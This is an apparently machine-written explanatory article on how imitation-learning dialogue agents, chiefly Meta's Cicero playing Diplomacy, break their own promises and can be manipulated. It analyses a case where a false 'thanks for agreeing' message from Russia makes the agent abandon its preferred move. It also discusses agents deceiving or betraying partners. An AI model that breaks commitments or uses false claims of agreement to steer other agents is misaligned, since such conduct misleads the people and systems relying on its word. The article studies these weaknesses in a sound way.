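# Exploitability of agents trained by imitating human dialogue transcripts

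## What imitation agents, commitments and exploitation are

An imitation agent is a computer program that holds conversations and takes actions by predicting what a person would say and do in its place. Its builders collect logs of people talking and acting, then train one model to predict the next message and another to predict the next action. These agents write fluent messages and make plausible moves, but they are known to promise one action and take another, and other parties can persuade them to act against their own interest.

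The clearest documented case comes from Cicero, an agent Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Meta tested Cicero's imitation models on their own.

### Learning from transcripts

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in view of the text so far. To train it on transcripts, engineers cut each conversation into pairs. One half of the pair, x, holds everything the speaker could see up to some moment, and the other half, y, is the message the speaker then wrote. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded messages become as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. In practice the computer minimises a loss,

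loss = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the message. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to each token the person really wrote. Whether the message was honest, or whether its writer acted on it an hour later, has no place in the formula.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning: the model is given the situation a human was in and learns to predict the human's action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as learning a direct mapping from situations to actions without modelling the reward the demonstrator was after. The usual loss, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it, is −(1/N) Σ log π(aₖ | sₖ), where π is the policy, sₖ is the k-th recorded situation and aₖ is what the human did there.

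Suppose the logs contain 100 cases of one situation, and the player attacked in 80 and defended in 20. The policy with the lowest loss attacks with probability 0.8, whether or not attacking was the better move. The players who defended may all have had a good reason that the logs do not show. In that case, an agent that samples its moves from this policy will defend at random one time in five.

Messages and actions can come from separate models. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) started with a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on internet text and further trained it to predict players' messages. A different network took the board, recent moves and conversation as input and output a player's moves as a line of text. For simulated games, they built what they called an imitation agent, in which imitation models chose both the moves to play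 and the moves each message would be about. The training inputs included a rating of the player's skill from 1 to 5, and during play the team set this rating to 5 so that the agent would copy the stronger players.

### The game and its records

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. The number of centres a player controls determines how many armies and fleets they may keep, and a player who controls 18 wins outright.

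Before each round of moves, the players talk privately in pairs about anything they like, and then all submit their orders at the same time. The rules don't bind players to anything they say, so a player can agree to a truce with a neighbour and attack that neighbour minutes later.

Players negotiate because of an order called support. A unit that attacks an occupied region alone normally fails, because one unit against one is a standoff. If a second unit supports the attack, it succeeds two against one, unless the defender also has support. The supporting unit may belong to another player. A support order must name the exact move it backs (for example, the fleet in the North Sea supports the army in Belgium to Holland), so if the army's owner changes plan, the fleet's turn is wasted. Players seldom make much progress alone, so a reliable partner is very valuable.

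Most Diplomacy games end without an outright winner. In the games that Bakhtin and colleagues ran, play stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, which is the baseline for judging Diplomacy scores.

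The transcripts came from webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy online. The dataset covers 125,261 games. Players exchanged messages in 40,408 of them, sending 12,901,662 in all, or about 320 per game. The site removed names and other personal details before sharing the records. The records show who wrote what to whom and which orders followed, but not what any player was planning when they wrote.

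Cicero has three parts. A dialogue model writes candidate messages, each based on an intent, meaning a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. A strategic reasoning module predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's moves with a planning algorithm, piKL, that balances expected score against closeness to human play. Filters remove candidate messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position. In 40 games against people in an online league between August and October 2022, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Cicero as a whole is more than an imitation agent, but its planner starts from the predictions of an imitation model. The weakness in question belongs to that model when its predictions are played directly as moves.

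### Commitments, and two separate failures

A commitment is a statement by the agent about its own future action, specific enough for the listener to rely on. "I will support your army into Belgium this turn" is a commitment, but "I always like to see Germany do well" is not, because no order the speaker could give would contradict it. Many commitments in Diplomacy are conditional. For example, England may promise to leave the Channel if France pulls its fleet back. England breaks this promise only if France withdraws and England stays.

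Comparing a player's messages with their orders shows whether they kept a commitment, but not why they broke it. A human who breaks a promise may have lied from the start, or may have changed their mind after hearing something from a third player. An imitation agent may have done neither, because a model can write a promise even if no move has been chosen.

Two different things can go wrong with an imitation agent. It may break a commitment, for example by telling France to expect support into Belgium and then ordering its fleet elsewhere, so that France's attack fails. Or another player's message may lead it to act against its own interests, as when Russia writes a sentence and the agent gives up a move that served it well for one that serves Russia. In the test that Bakhtin and colleagues report, the sentence was a thank-you for an agreement that nobody had made. *CICERO* (2022), Meta's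 announcement, calls an agent that chooses its actions by supervised learning alone "relatively weak and highly exploitable".

Either failure can occur without the other. If an agent's moves come from a model that never sees the conversation, other players can't influence those moves through messages, but the agent will keep its promises only by luck. An agent that always makes the moves implied by the latest message would keep many of its agreements, but any neighbour could manipulate it. Tying an agent's moves more closely to the dialogue so that it keeps its word may therefore make it easier to manipulate.

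### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows the agent's policy can gain by playing the best reply to it. In a game with two players where one side's gain is the other's loss (a two-player zero-sum game), the definition is exact. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) states it in the form

exploitability of π = maxσ u(σ, π) − v*.

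Here σ is any policy the opponent could use, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average payoff against the agent's policy π, and v* is the opponent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

Suppose an agent hides a coin in its left or right hand and an opponent guesses which. The opponent wins one point from the agent for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. In equilibrium the agent picks each hand half the time, so v* is 0. If the agent instead learned from records of people who chose the right hand 70% of the time, the opponent's best reply is to always guess the right hand. This earns an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points a round, so the agent's exploitability is 0.4.

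Suppose the opponent can speak before guessing, and some remark makes the agent choose the right hand 95% of the time. The opponent will make that remark, guess the right hand and collect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on average. Messages are among the opponent's possible actions, so σ includes them. If sending messages doesn't reduce the opponent's payoff, an agent whose moves depend on the conversation is as exploitable as it is after whichever available message helps the opponent most. An agent playing the equilibrium would still choose at random, no matter what the opponent said.

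Papers calculate exploitability differently, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds together what each of the two players could gain against the other's policy, while *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) takes the average. If the guesser in the coin game plays perfectly and the hider hides the coin in the right hand 70% of the time, the pair scores 0.4 by the sum and 0.2 by the average. The best reply is also hard to find. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that an exact answer requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play, and that a two-player form of poker already has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. A game with free conversation has too many to enumerate.

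Exploitability is a less precise concept with seven players. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain result however the opponent plays, which gives a fixed value to measure exploitability against. Bakhtin and colleagues note that equilibrium play carries no such guarantee in other games. Two of a player's rivals can work together, and one rival's gain may come at a fourth player's expense. One can still ask how much each player would gain by changing policy while the other six keep theirs, but the answer no longer limits how much a player can lose.

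For Diplomacy, researchers use a rougher measure. They play one challenger against six copies of the agent under study over many games and see how far the challenger's average score rises above one seventh (14.3%). Bakhtin and colleagues played 280 games for each pairing, 40 from each of the seven starting positions. The challenger is whatever agent the researchers have, and a best reply would score at least as well. A high score therefore shows that the agent is exploitable, but a score near 14.3% may only mean that the researchers didn't test a challenger that could exploit it.

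### Where models still learn to copy conversation

Researchers have continued to train models on human dialogue since Cicero. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested which kind of training best predicts what a person will say next. They used a model with 3 billion parameters and about 11,000 written conversations on everyday topics to compare maximum likelihood with training on a score from a second language model, which judged how close a reply came in meaning and content to what the person had said. They measured the average log-probability that the trained model gave to real human replies, where closer to zero is better. The average was −3.56 before training and −1.72 after maximum likelihood training. Training on the judge's score lowered it to −4.4, or to −10.2 when the model wrote out some reasoning first. The judge's scores rose while the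 replies grew long and effusive.

The best result, −1.24, came from a variant that let the model reason before replying but rewarded the reasoning only when it made the real human reply more probable. When two annotators compared 100 of this model's replies with what the person had said, they preferred the model's 49.75% of the time, against 47.25% for plain maximum likelihood. That difference is too small to mean much in a sample of 100, but the judge-trained models did not win a single comparison, which is a much clearer difference. Training a model to match what people said remains hard to beat for making it sound human. These conversations involve no moves or stakes, however, so the result is not evidence about whether a model that sounds human acts sensibly.

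In practice, imitation agents are mainly used as simulated users, which play the customer so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained a model on the human side of real chats with assistants. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that such simulators sound natural but wander off task, and may end the conversation before asking for everything the task requires. They trained such a model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding whole conversations for covering the task and passing as human. By their criteria, 46.2% of the resulting conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

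The assistants the public uses are further from pure imitation. They too begin by predicting human text, but their developers then train them to follow instructions and keep to one consistent voice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models before and after this further training. Before it, human dialogue was about as predictable to the models as their own output. Afterwards, their own output was very predictable to them and human dialogue much less so. A weakness in Cicero's imitation models therefore need not carry over unchanged to assistants in use in 2026.

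## Why an imitation agent breaks its own promises

### Two draws joined only by text

Suppose an imitation agent is playing England, and France asks for help taking Belgium. The agent draws a reply at random from its message model's predictions, such as "I'll support your army into Belgium this turn." The agent has not yet chosen England's orders. The model produced the sentence because people in similar positions often wrote something like it.

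The players keep talking, and when time runs out the program draws England's orders from the action model. The message m comes from p(m | x), where x is the situation, and the action a comes later from π(a | x, m, c), where c is everything the players said in between. The promise affects the second draw only as a line of text in the input. If people who wrote such lines usually gave the support order, that order will be likely. But the agent has no stored decision to support France that it could keep or revise.

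Before each message, the imitation agent that Bakhtin and colleagues tested sampled an intent z from a model of what people tend to talk about, P(z | x), and then wrote a message m to fit it. The agent drew its moves from a separate distribution, P(a | x), so the intent was not a plan for those moves. Sampling an intent and then a message also gives the same distribution of messages as copying people directly, because P(m | x) = Σ P(m | x, z) P(z | x), summed over the intents z.

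Suppose that people broke 10% of promises like England's. A well-trained action model will give a probability of 10% to the sets of orders that leave out the support, so the agent will break such promises about one time in ten. If both models match the human distributions exactly, then, leaving c aside, the product p(m | x) π(a | x, m) is the human probability of that message followed by that move, and the agent breaks its word as often as people did. With a weaker action model that makes little use of the conversation, the agent will break its word more often.

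At this rate the agent keeps five promises in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and ten in a row with probability 35%. These figures assume that breaches are independent, which isn't how people behave. If four players in five always keep their word and the fifth breaks half of the promises he makes, the overall breach rate is still 10%, but 81% of players will keep five in a row. A model whose input includes its own record could reproduce some of this consistency, since a player who has kept four promises is probably one of the reliable ones.

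An imitation agent may also break a promise because the promise is no longer in its input. Cicero's message and action models took in at most 2,048 tokens, including the description of the board. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so even an input containing nothing else would have room for only seven tokens per message by the end. Older messages therefore have to be dropped. If England promises in spring to leave Norway alone next year, that message may have dropped out of the input by the time next year's orders are due, and then it has no effect on them.

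Even an agent that breaks promises as often as people do will break the wrong ones. Suppose that, out of 100 promises, breaking any of 10 gains two supply centres, while breaking any of the other 90 loses one because an ally turns hostile. A player who breaks only the 10 gains 20 centres. An agent that breaks 10% of its promises at random will, on average, break one of the 10 and nine of the 90, for a net loss of seven centres, which is worse than keeping every promise. A real action model falls between the selective player and the random agent, because it has learned that some board positions tend to precede betrayal.

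Always playing the most probable orders instead of drawing at random makes the agent steadier but not reliable. The model gives probabilities to complete sets of orders, and a promise concerns only one order in the set. If seven different sets include the promised support and have a probability of 10% each, while one set without it has 30%, the agent will choose the set without it every time, even though 70% of people would have kept the promise.

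### What the records contain

The 10% in this example is an assumption. Game logs alone can't show how often people lie in Diplomacy, so Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, recruited experienced players and asked them to label messages during play. Senders marked whether each message was truthful, and receivers marked whether they believed it. A lie was defined as a statement the sender knew to be false and made in order to deceive the receiver. Senders marked about 5% of the dataset's 17,289 messages as lies.

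*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure in 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. The people marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies. They lied more often to Cicero (about 5% of messages) than to each other (2%). They knew in advance that a bot was playing, so the 2% may be a better guide to ordinary play in this group.

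The same study measured broken promises separately from lies. It used a parser trained to turn messages into moves, and counted a commitment as broken if the move a player had promised was missing from that player's final orders. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counted as a promise. By this test, people broke a commitment to another person in 35 of 2,276 messages, or 1.5%. But only about half of the breaches the test flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71% of the real ones. If those rates held here, the true number would be closer to 25. The test also missed promises that name no move, as when a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey and didn't mean it.

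These are rates per message, and many messages promise nothing. Annotators who reviewed 8,878 utterances from earlier games to build the parser's training data found no intended move in about half of them. If one message in seven contains a specific promise, breaking promises in 1.5% of messages means breaking about 10% of promises, so the 10% is a reasonable guess but not a measurement.

Some of the broken promises in a log were lies when they were made. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) describes an exchange in which Germany proposes a joint campaign and offers support. Austria calls the plan perfect, says it is happy to follow through, thanks Germany and then immediately betrays it. An imitation agent's message model learns from this to accept such offers warmly, and its action model learns that an attack sometimes follows. Neither model's data includes Austria's decision to attack,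 which it made before replying.

Players made other promises sincerely but changed their plans after further talk. Wongkamjan and colleagues had players enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, which made these changes visible. When one person suggested a new move to another, the second person adopted it 21% of the time. Players also break some promises by mistake, such as by entering the wrong move.

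The wording of a promise gives a model little help in telling sincere promises from false ones. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people sent each other 45 lies and suspected 162 messages, but only five of the suspected messages were lies. If players with a strong interest in spotting lies usually miss them, a model trained to predict the next move is unlikely to find a clear signal in the same words. It will therefore assign some probability to betrayal after nearly every friendly promise. Cicero's builders tried to reduce that probability by removing suspected lies from the data for one of their models.

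### Cicero and the move to Venice

Bakhtin and colleagues published an example of Cicero contradicting itself in a test game, in which Cicero played Austria and one of the paper's authors played Italy. Austria asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and bring another army from Apulia into Venice. Italy replied that this was already the plan. Later, Austria said it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy was planning to hold there. Italy pointed out that the move had been Austria's suggestion, but agreed to hold in Venice and offered support into the Aegean. Austria said all was well in that case and accepted the support.

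A person who had changed their mind would probably have said so, or at least apologised when Italy objected. Austria instead treated the move as Italy's idea in its second message. It had access to the text of its earlier request, but nothing required the new message to agree with it.

The example comes from the full Cicero, with its planner and filters running, so it isn't a direct observation of the imitation agent. It also shows a conflict between two messages, not an order that broke a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues present it as an example of the contradictions language models commonly produce. Another possible explanation is that Cicero's intents changed, since it recomputed them every time it sent or received a message. The planner may have selected a different move for Italy by the second message, and the dialogue model may have generated a message about the new move without mentioning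 the old one. Under either explanation, planning the current move doesn't by itself make an agent stand by what it said before.

### Four kinds of breach

An agent may break a promise for any of four reasons.

England's broken promise to France in the opening example was incoherent, meaning that no plan lay behind the words. Replaying the same position and conversation many times can reveal this, because such an agent will support France in most runs and abandon it in others. Imitation explains this kind of breach more directly than any other. Bakhtin and colleagues have some evidence of how often messages match plans when a model writes without seeing the plan. Expert players compared the model's messages with the agent's planned moves in 126 situations and judged 83% of them consistent. The rate for actual promises was probably lower, since a message that mentions no moves can hardly contradict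 a plan.

A promise can also be empty, meaning the agent could never have kept it. In Diplomacy, fleets can't move inland, so a promise to sail a fleet into Munich is worthless. People make such mistakes too, but a model has an additional reason to make them, because it learns what players say about moves without being given the rules as constraints. Bakhtin and colleagues found that their dialogue model often discussed impossible plans. In the same 126 situations, the experts judged 62% of messages consistent with the board when the model saw only the conversation, and 84% when it saw the board as well.

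Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a replanned breach in which Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. They still count this as deception, because England may have relied on the agreement. An imitation agent can produce the same sequence of events. Its action model has learned that players often defend after hearing of an attack, so a late warning about France makes the move to Denmark more likely. Deleting the warning and rerunning the turn makes the breach rarer. But a true replanned breach needs a planner, and Cicero is a better candidate than the imitation agent, which had no plan to change.

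That leaves the strategic breach, where a player breaks a promise to gain something. Austria's betrayal of Germany is an example, and an imitation agent trained on enough such games will copy it, often in positions where betrayal does help the agent. Testing whether the agent betrays for gain would require changing only what it stands to gain, for example by making the captured centre worth no points. A strategic player would then stop betraying its ally, while an imitation agent would carry on much as before unless the records included games with that scoring. Imitation can therefore explain why an agent's betrayals resemble strategic ones, but it can't explain betrayals that follow the agent's own gains more closely than human betrayals did.

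### Imitating a dialogue or taking part in one

In *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*, published four years before Cicero, Cohen (2018) argued that a network trained on human conversations imitates dialogue rather than participating in it. One of his examples is a chatbot that said it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Each time, the program had drawn one of the common answers to the question. He also discusses the replies that Google's email software suggests, which often suit the message, but the user still has to supply the intention by choosing one.

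Cohen holds that an intention leads to action and comes with a commitment to carry it out. Someone who intends to do something and fails will try again, as long as they believe it is still possible. He claims that chatbots trained on transcripts don't do this, because they aren't trying to bring anything about by speaking. He proposes instead that a single planner choose both what to say and what to do. Such a system could answer "why did you say that?" by pointing to the plan. England's promise and its support order would then be two steps of one plan, and the breach in the opening example could not occur by accident.

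Jonathan May, a co-author of the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, made a similar complaint about Cicero in an article from the USC Information Sciences Institute: "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before." This is an informal judgement, and Cicero had a planner guiding its messages, so we can't infer from his remark how much prediction alone could achieve.

A good reply to Cohen is that people's messages depend on their plans, so a model that infers the plan behind a conversation should predict the next message better than one that doesn't. Training rewards better prediction, so with enough data it should push a model towards representing what speakers intend. Bakhtin and colleagues' results give this some support, because they show that plans carry information about what people write. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely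 tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Showing the model the board lowered perplexity from 8.02 to 7.94, and adding the planned moves lowered it further to 7.70. However, the researchers had used the message itself to infer each plan, so the gain overstates what a model could achieve by guessing the plan in advance.

The reply also weakens Cohen's examples. People seldom claim to be a lawyer and then a doctor in the same conversation, so a good predictor that can see the first answer will rarely give the second. People also try again when they fail, and a good predictor will copy that too. The faults in these examples came from weak predictors, and better training can remove them.

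Even a perfect predictor would not necessarily keep its word. Suppose a model playing England predicts, from everything England has said, that 90% of players in this position intend to help France and 10% intend to attack. The prediction may be accurate, but the model hasn't adopted either intention, so it will still attack one time in ten. Better prediction brings the agent's rate of broken promises closer to the human rate, but won't take it below that rate unless the builders change whom the agent imitates. Cohen was right that a model can represent an intention accurately without being committed to it. If France asks why the support never came, the agent can write the kind of excuse a person would have given, but it had no reason of its own for withholding support.

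## How a false claim of agreement changes the agent's action

An imitation agent does not store its decisions, so when another player claims that it agreed to something, it can check the claim only against the text of the conversation. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, one false sentence changed the agent's move.

### Thanks for an agreement nobody made

England starts the game on an island, so its army can reach the continent only by convoy, an order in which a fleet carries the army across the sea. In the example, England has made its opening moves and can convoy its army to either of two supply centres, Norway or Belgium. Cicero's imitation policy gave a probability of about 94% to the Norway convoy, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as a natural follow-up to England's opening.

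Russia then wrote to England: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel [Belgium] this turn!" England had never agreed to this. Russia had good reason to want it, because Norway, unlike Belgium, borders Russian territory. With this message added to its input, the same model assigned an 85% probability to convoying the army to Belgium.

Before the message, the probability of Belgium was at most about 6%, or odds of 1 to 16. Afterwards the odds were nearly 6 to 1 in favour, so the message multiplied them by roughly 90 or more.

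The researchers chose this single position as an illustration. The 85% is the probability of a move in that position, not the share of attempts that succeed. Estimating a success rate would require trying false thanks in many positions and counting the failures as well. The example shows that Russia could largely choose England's move, but not how much England lost, since Belgium is worth as much as Norway if the army gets there.

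An example from Meta's announcement shows the loss more clearly. A player tells the agent, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" Paris is one of the three centres where France can build new units, and a neighbour can capture it if France leaves it empty. Meta says the agent might move out even when doing so is a clear blunder, because similar messages appear in the training data only when players had reached an agreement. Meta offers this as an illustration, without probabilities. Both examples concern the imitation policy alone, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's planner eliminates the weakness.

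Cicero's builders also used this sensitivity. To work out which moves a recorded message was about, they gave an action model the conversation up to that message and added two invented lines, in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders." On 194 messages that they had labelled by hand, the added lines raised the share of predictions that contained the labelled orders from 87% to 93%. These conversations often contained a real proposal, so the change was less absurd than England's. Still, the result is some evidence that invented signs of agreement shift predicted moves in more than one hand-picked position.

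### Evidence of an agreement, or the cause of a move

Bakhtin and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because imitation learning gets the causality wrong. In human games, players rarely thank someone for agreeing unless that person did agree. The agreement leads one player to write the thanks and the other to make the move, so the two occur together in the logs even though the thanks didn't cause the move. An agent trained to imitate those logs would then act as if the thanks were a reason to move.

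The mistake is confusing two probabilities. P(action | message) is the probability of the action when a player had some reason to write the message. P(action | do(message)) is the probability of the action if an experimenter inserted the message into random conversations, regardless of what the players had agreed. Behavioural cloning estimates P(action | message), because the logs contain only messages that players chose to write. But an opponent who sends false thanks to everyone does so regardless of any agreement, like the experimenter, so P(action | do(message)) is the relevant probability.

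Suppose that 20% of talks about a move end in agreement, and that thanks follow 30% of the agreements and 0.1% of the talks that ended without one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a message of thanks reflects a real agreement:

P(agreement | thanks) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 0.06 / 0.0608 = 98.7%.

Now suppose the opponent sends thanks after every talk. The message is then equally likely with and without an agreement, and the probability falls back to where it began:

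P(agreement | thanks) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 20%.

To get from agreements to moves, suppose that players make the move 90% of the time if they agreed to it and 5% of the time if they didn't. Then

P(move | thanks) = 0.987 × 0.9 + 0.013 × 0.05 = 89%,

P(move | do(thanks)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%.

A well-trained imitation agent will make the move 89% of the time after any message of thanks, including a false one. If people ignored the false messages, they would make the move 22% of the time against an opponent who always sends thanks.

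These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the model may have learned the human pattern correctly. An accurate forecaster would go from 6% to 85% only if thanks for a convoy to Belgium were about 90 times as common before turns in which England went there as before turns in which it didn't. That ratio is plausible for honest players. In the worked example, thanks are 300 times as common after an agreement as after none. The prediction stops being accurate when a player writes the thanks in order to bring about the move.

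P(action | do(message)) isn't the right guide to every message, however, because an agent that treated everything it received as a random insertion would ignore offers, warnings and honest thanks. The weight a message deserves depends on the sender. In the example, an opponent who sends false thanks after 7.5% of failed talks lowers the probability of a real agreement to one half, because false thanks are then as frequent as honest ones. An agent trained on logs has in effect learned a single rate of false thanks, the rate among the players in the logs, which any opponent can exceed.

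### A driver that waits for its own brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a similar mistake in self-driving cars. It illustrates the mistake with two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network that receives the full images learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. The other network drives well, even though it has less information.

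"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses the term causal misidentification for cases where a cloned policy fails because it has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions. The paper tested for this in five simple control tasks, three of them Atari video games, by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks trained without this addition approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the network that received the number predicted the expert's actions more accurately in demonstrations it hadn't trained on, but it played worse.

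This last result matters for Cicero because researchers usually test an imitation model by how well it predicts human actions in games kept out of training. If thanks are almost always honest in those games too, a model that relies on them will do well on this test. Someone has to insert a false message to find the fault, as Bakhtin and colleagues did.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the task itself, and keep the one that earns the highest reward. In the two simplest tasks, this took tens of trials. Alternatively, the learner can ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, though this didn't work in the Atari games.

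The remedy would be hard to apply to England because it needs inputs that separate into distinct variables, such as a light and a pedestrian, and a conversation doesn't divide so neatly. A driver also loses nothing by ignoring the brake light, whereas England would lose information about what its partner expects if it ignored honest thanks. The brake light depends on the car's own behaviour, but another player can mislead England just by writing that Belgium is agreed.

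*GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze recordings to reduce causal confusion in cloned policies. The recordings show where people looked while demonstrating a task, which gives additional evidence of what they were responding to. The equivalent for Diplomacy would be a record of which messages a player relied on when choosing orders, but the webDiplomacy logs don't contain this.

### Could the model have known that nobody agreed?

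The causal account doesn't fully explain why the thanks changed the prediction. The action model's input includes the conversation, which shows whether England agreed, so the thanks add almost no information about the move. P(move | thanks, conversation) is then the same as P(move | do(thanks), conversation), and an accurate model given the whole conversation should have kept the probability of Belgium at about 6%.

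In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object to de Haan and colleagues that the supposed hidden causes in the driving and control tasks are among the network's inputs, so there is no confounding by the standard definition. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, behavioural cloning would learn the right policy. They blame the failures on limited data or an inadequate model, which leads the learner to rely on a feature that predicts well in the recordings but badly afterwards. But they accept that a cause truly hidden from the learner would do harm even with unlimited data.

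England's switch therefore has two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is a causal misreading, in which the model takes thanks as evidence of an agreement it can't see. This requires the training data to contain such hidden agreements, and it probably contains many. In long games, an agreement may have dropped out of the action model's input by the time a player gives thanks for it. Players may also agree in vague terms ("sounds good") or talk outside the site. In all these cases, the thanks refer to a real agreement. A model trained on enough of them will correctly learn to trust thanks, but will be wrong when Russia gives thanks for an agreement that was never made.

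The other explanation is a lack of examples. The conversation may contain everything the model needs to detect a false claim, but if almost all thanks in the logs follow an agreement, training does little to teach it to check. With the rates used earlier, 100,000 talks would produce 6,000 honest messages of thanks and 80 false ones. A model that treats every message of thanks as proof of agreement would be wrong in 80 talks, or 0.08% of the total, and correcting this would barely lower its loss. Against an opponent who always sends thanks, the same model would be wrong in 80% of talks, a thousand times as often.

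The position slightly favours a lack of examples as the explanation. It comes soon after the opening, when the conversations are still fairly short, so the model probably had most or all of England's messages to Russia in its input. A good predictor would have learned that an agreement is unlikely to be missing from the input so early in the game. But a single position can't settle the matter, and a model could have picked up the habit from later turns, where agreements do go missing, and applied it here.

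### When the cause really is hidden

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a hidden cause can mislead even a model that predicts its training data perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but without the expert's knowledge of where the prize was, correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it chooses at random but still predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, because the model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is.

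A model makes an error called self-delusion when it treats its own action as evidence about the world. A proposed solution is to treat the model's outputs as interventions, written do(action), and everything from outside as ordinary evidence. Under this rule, Russia's message is ordinary evidence, so England's switch to Belgium is not a self-delusion.

If Russia thanks England for agreeing to a move when it hasn't, England's message model may well generate a reply like "No problem", as people usually do when thanked. The action model's input would then contain a line in which England itself appears to accept the move. In the logs, players who wrote this had normally made up their minds, but here England has made no such decision. The agent's own polite reply could thus support the false claim, even if Russia said nothing more.

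Ortega and colleagues argue that neither a more powerful model nor a dataset containing every possible exchange would remove the bias, because the records still wouldn't show what the expert knew. They add that the problem becomes small when the observations reveal this hidden cause. For England, this means that more data could help only when the conversation makes clear whether there was an agreement.

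*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes hidden causes from the problem that de Haan and colleagues studied. In a simulated recommendation system, an imitator learned from 100 demonstrations by an expert that had information the imitator lacked. The imitator achieved the best possible score when the hidden information was distributed as it had been in training, and its score fell as the distribution moved further from that. An agent that treats thanks as evidence of agreement should likewise do well among players as honest as those in the logs and worse as false claims become more common.

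Later work has tried to learn from such records anyway. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) starts from the finding that plain behavioural cloning fails to match the expert when a hidden disturbance affects both what the learner observes and what the expert does. The proposed method uses older parts of the history, which still influence the present situation but come from before the current disturbance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the expert's policy generally can't be recovered without further assumptions, so its method assumes that the disturbance fades after a known number of steps and is added to the expert's action. Neither assumption suits Diplomacy, because an agreement can last for years of game time and an order to convoy an army to Belgium isn't a number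 that noise can be added to.

### Telling the two explanations apart

A researcher could test this without retraining the model by inserting the false thanks into many positions in which England prefers Norway. In half of them, England would have said nothing about Belgium, and in the other half it would have just refused to go there. A model that has learned about unseen agreements should switch to Belgium much less often after a refusal, because a recent refusal makes such an agreement unlikely. A model that has never learned to check whether England agreed would switch about as often in both cases.

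A more decisive experiment would train several versions of the action model and measure how far false thanks shift each one. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to training | If agreements are hidden from the model | If examples are missing |
|---|---|---|
| More logs of the same kind | No improvement | Slow improvement, provided the logs contain some false thanks |
| A larger model | No improvement | Some improvement, if there are examples to learn from |
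| Longer inputs that hold the whole conversation | Improvement, where the agreement is in the text | Little improvement |
| False thanks inserted into random conversations | Improvement | Improvement |

More logs would help only slowly because false thanks, meaning thanks for an agreement that was never made, would remain the same small share of the data. Ten times as many logs would contain 800 false messages instead of 80, but also 60,000 honest ones. A flexible model can learn something from 800 examples, though the average training signal for doing so would be no stronger. If the logs contain no false thanks, more data of the same kind won't add any. A larger model might do better by drawing on its earlier training on internet text, where people sometimes claim agreements that don't exist.

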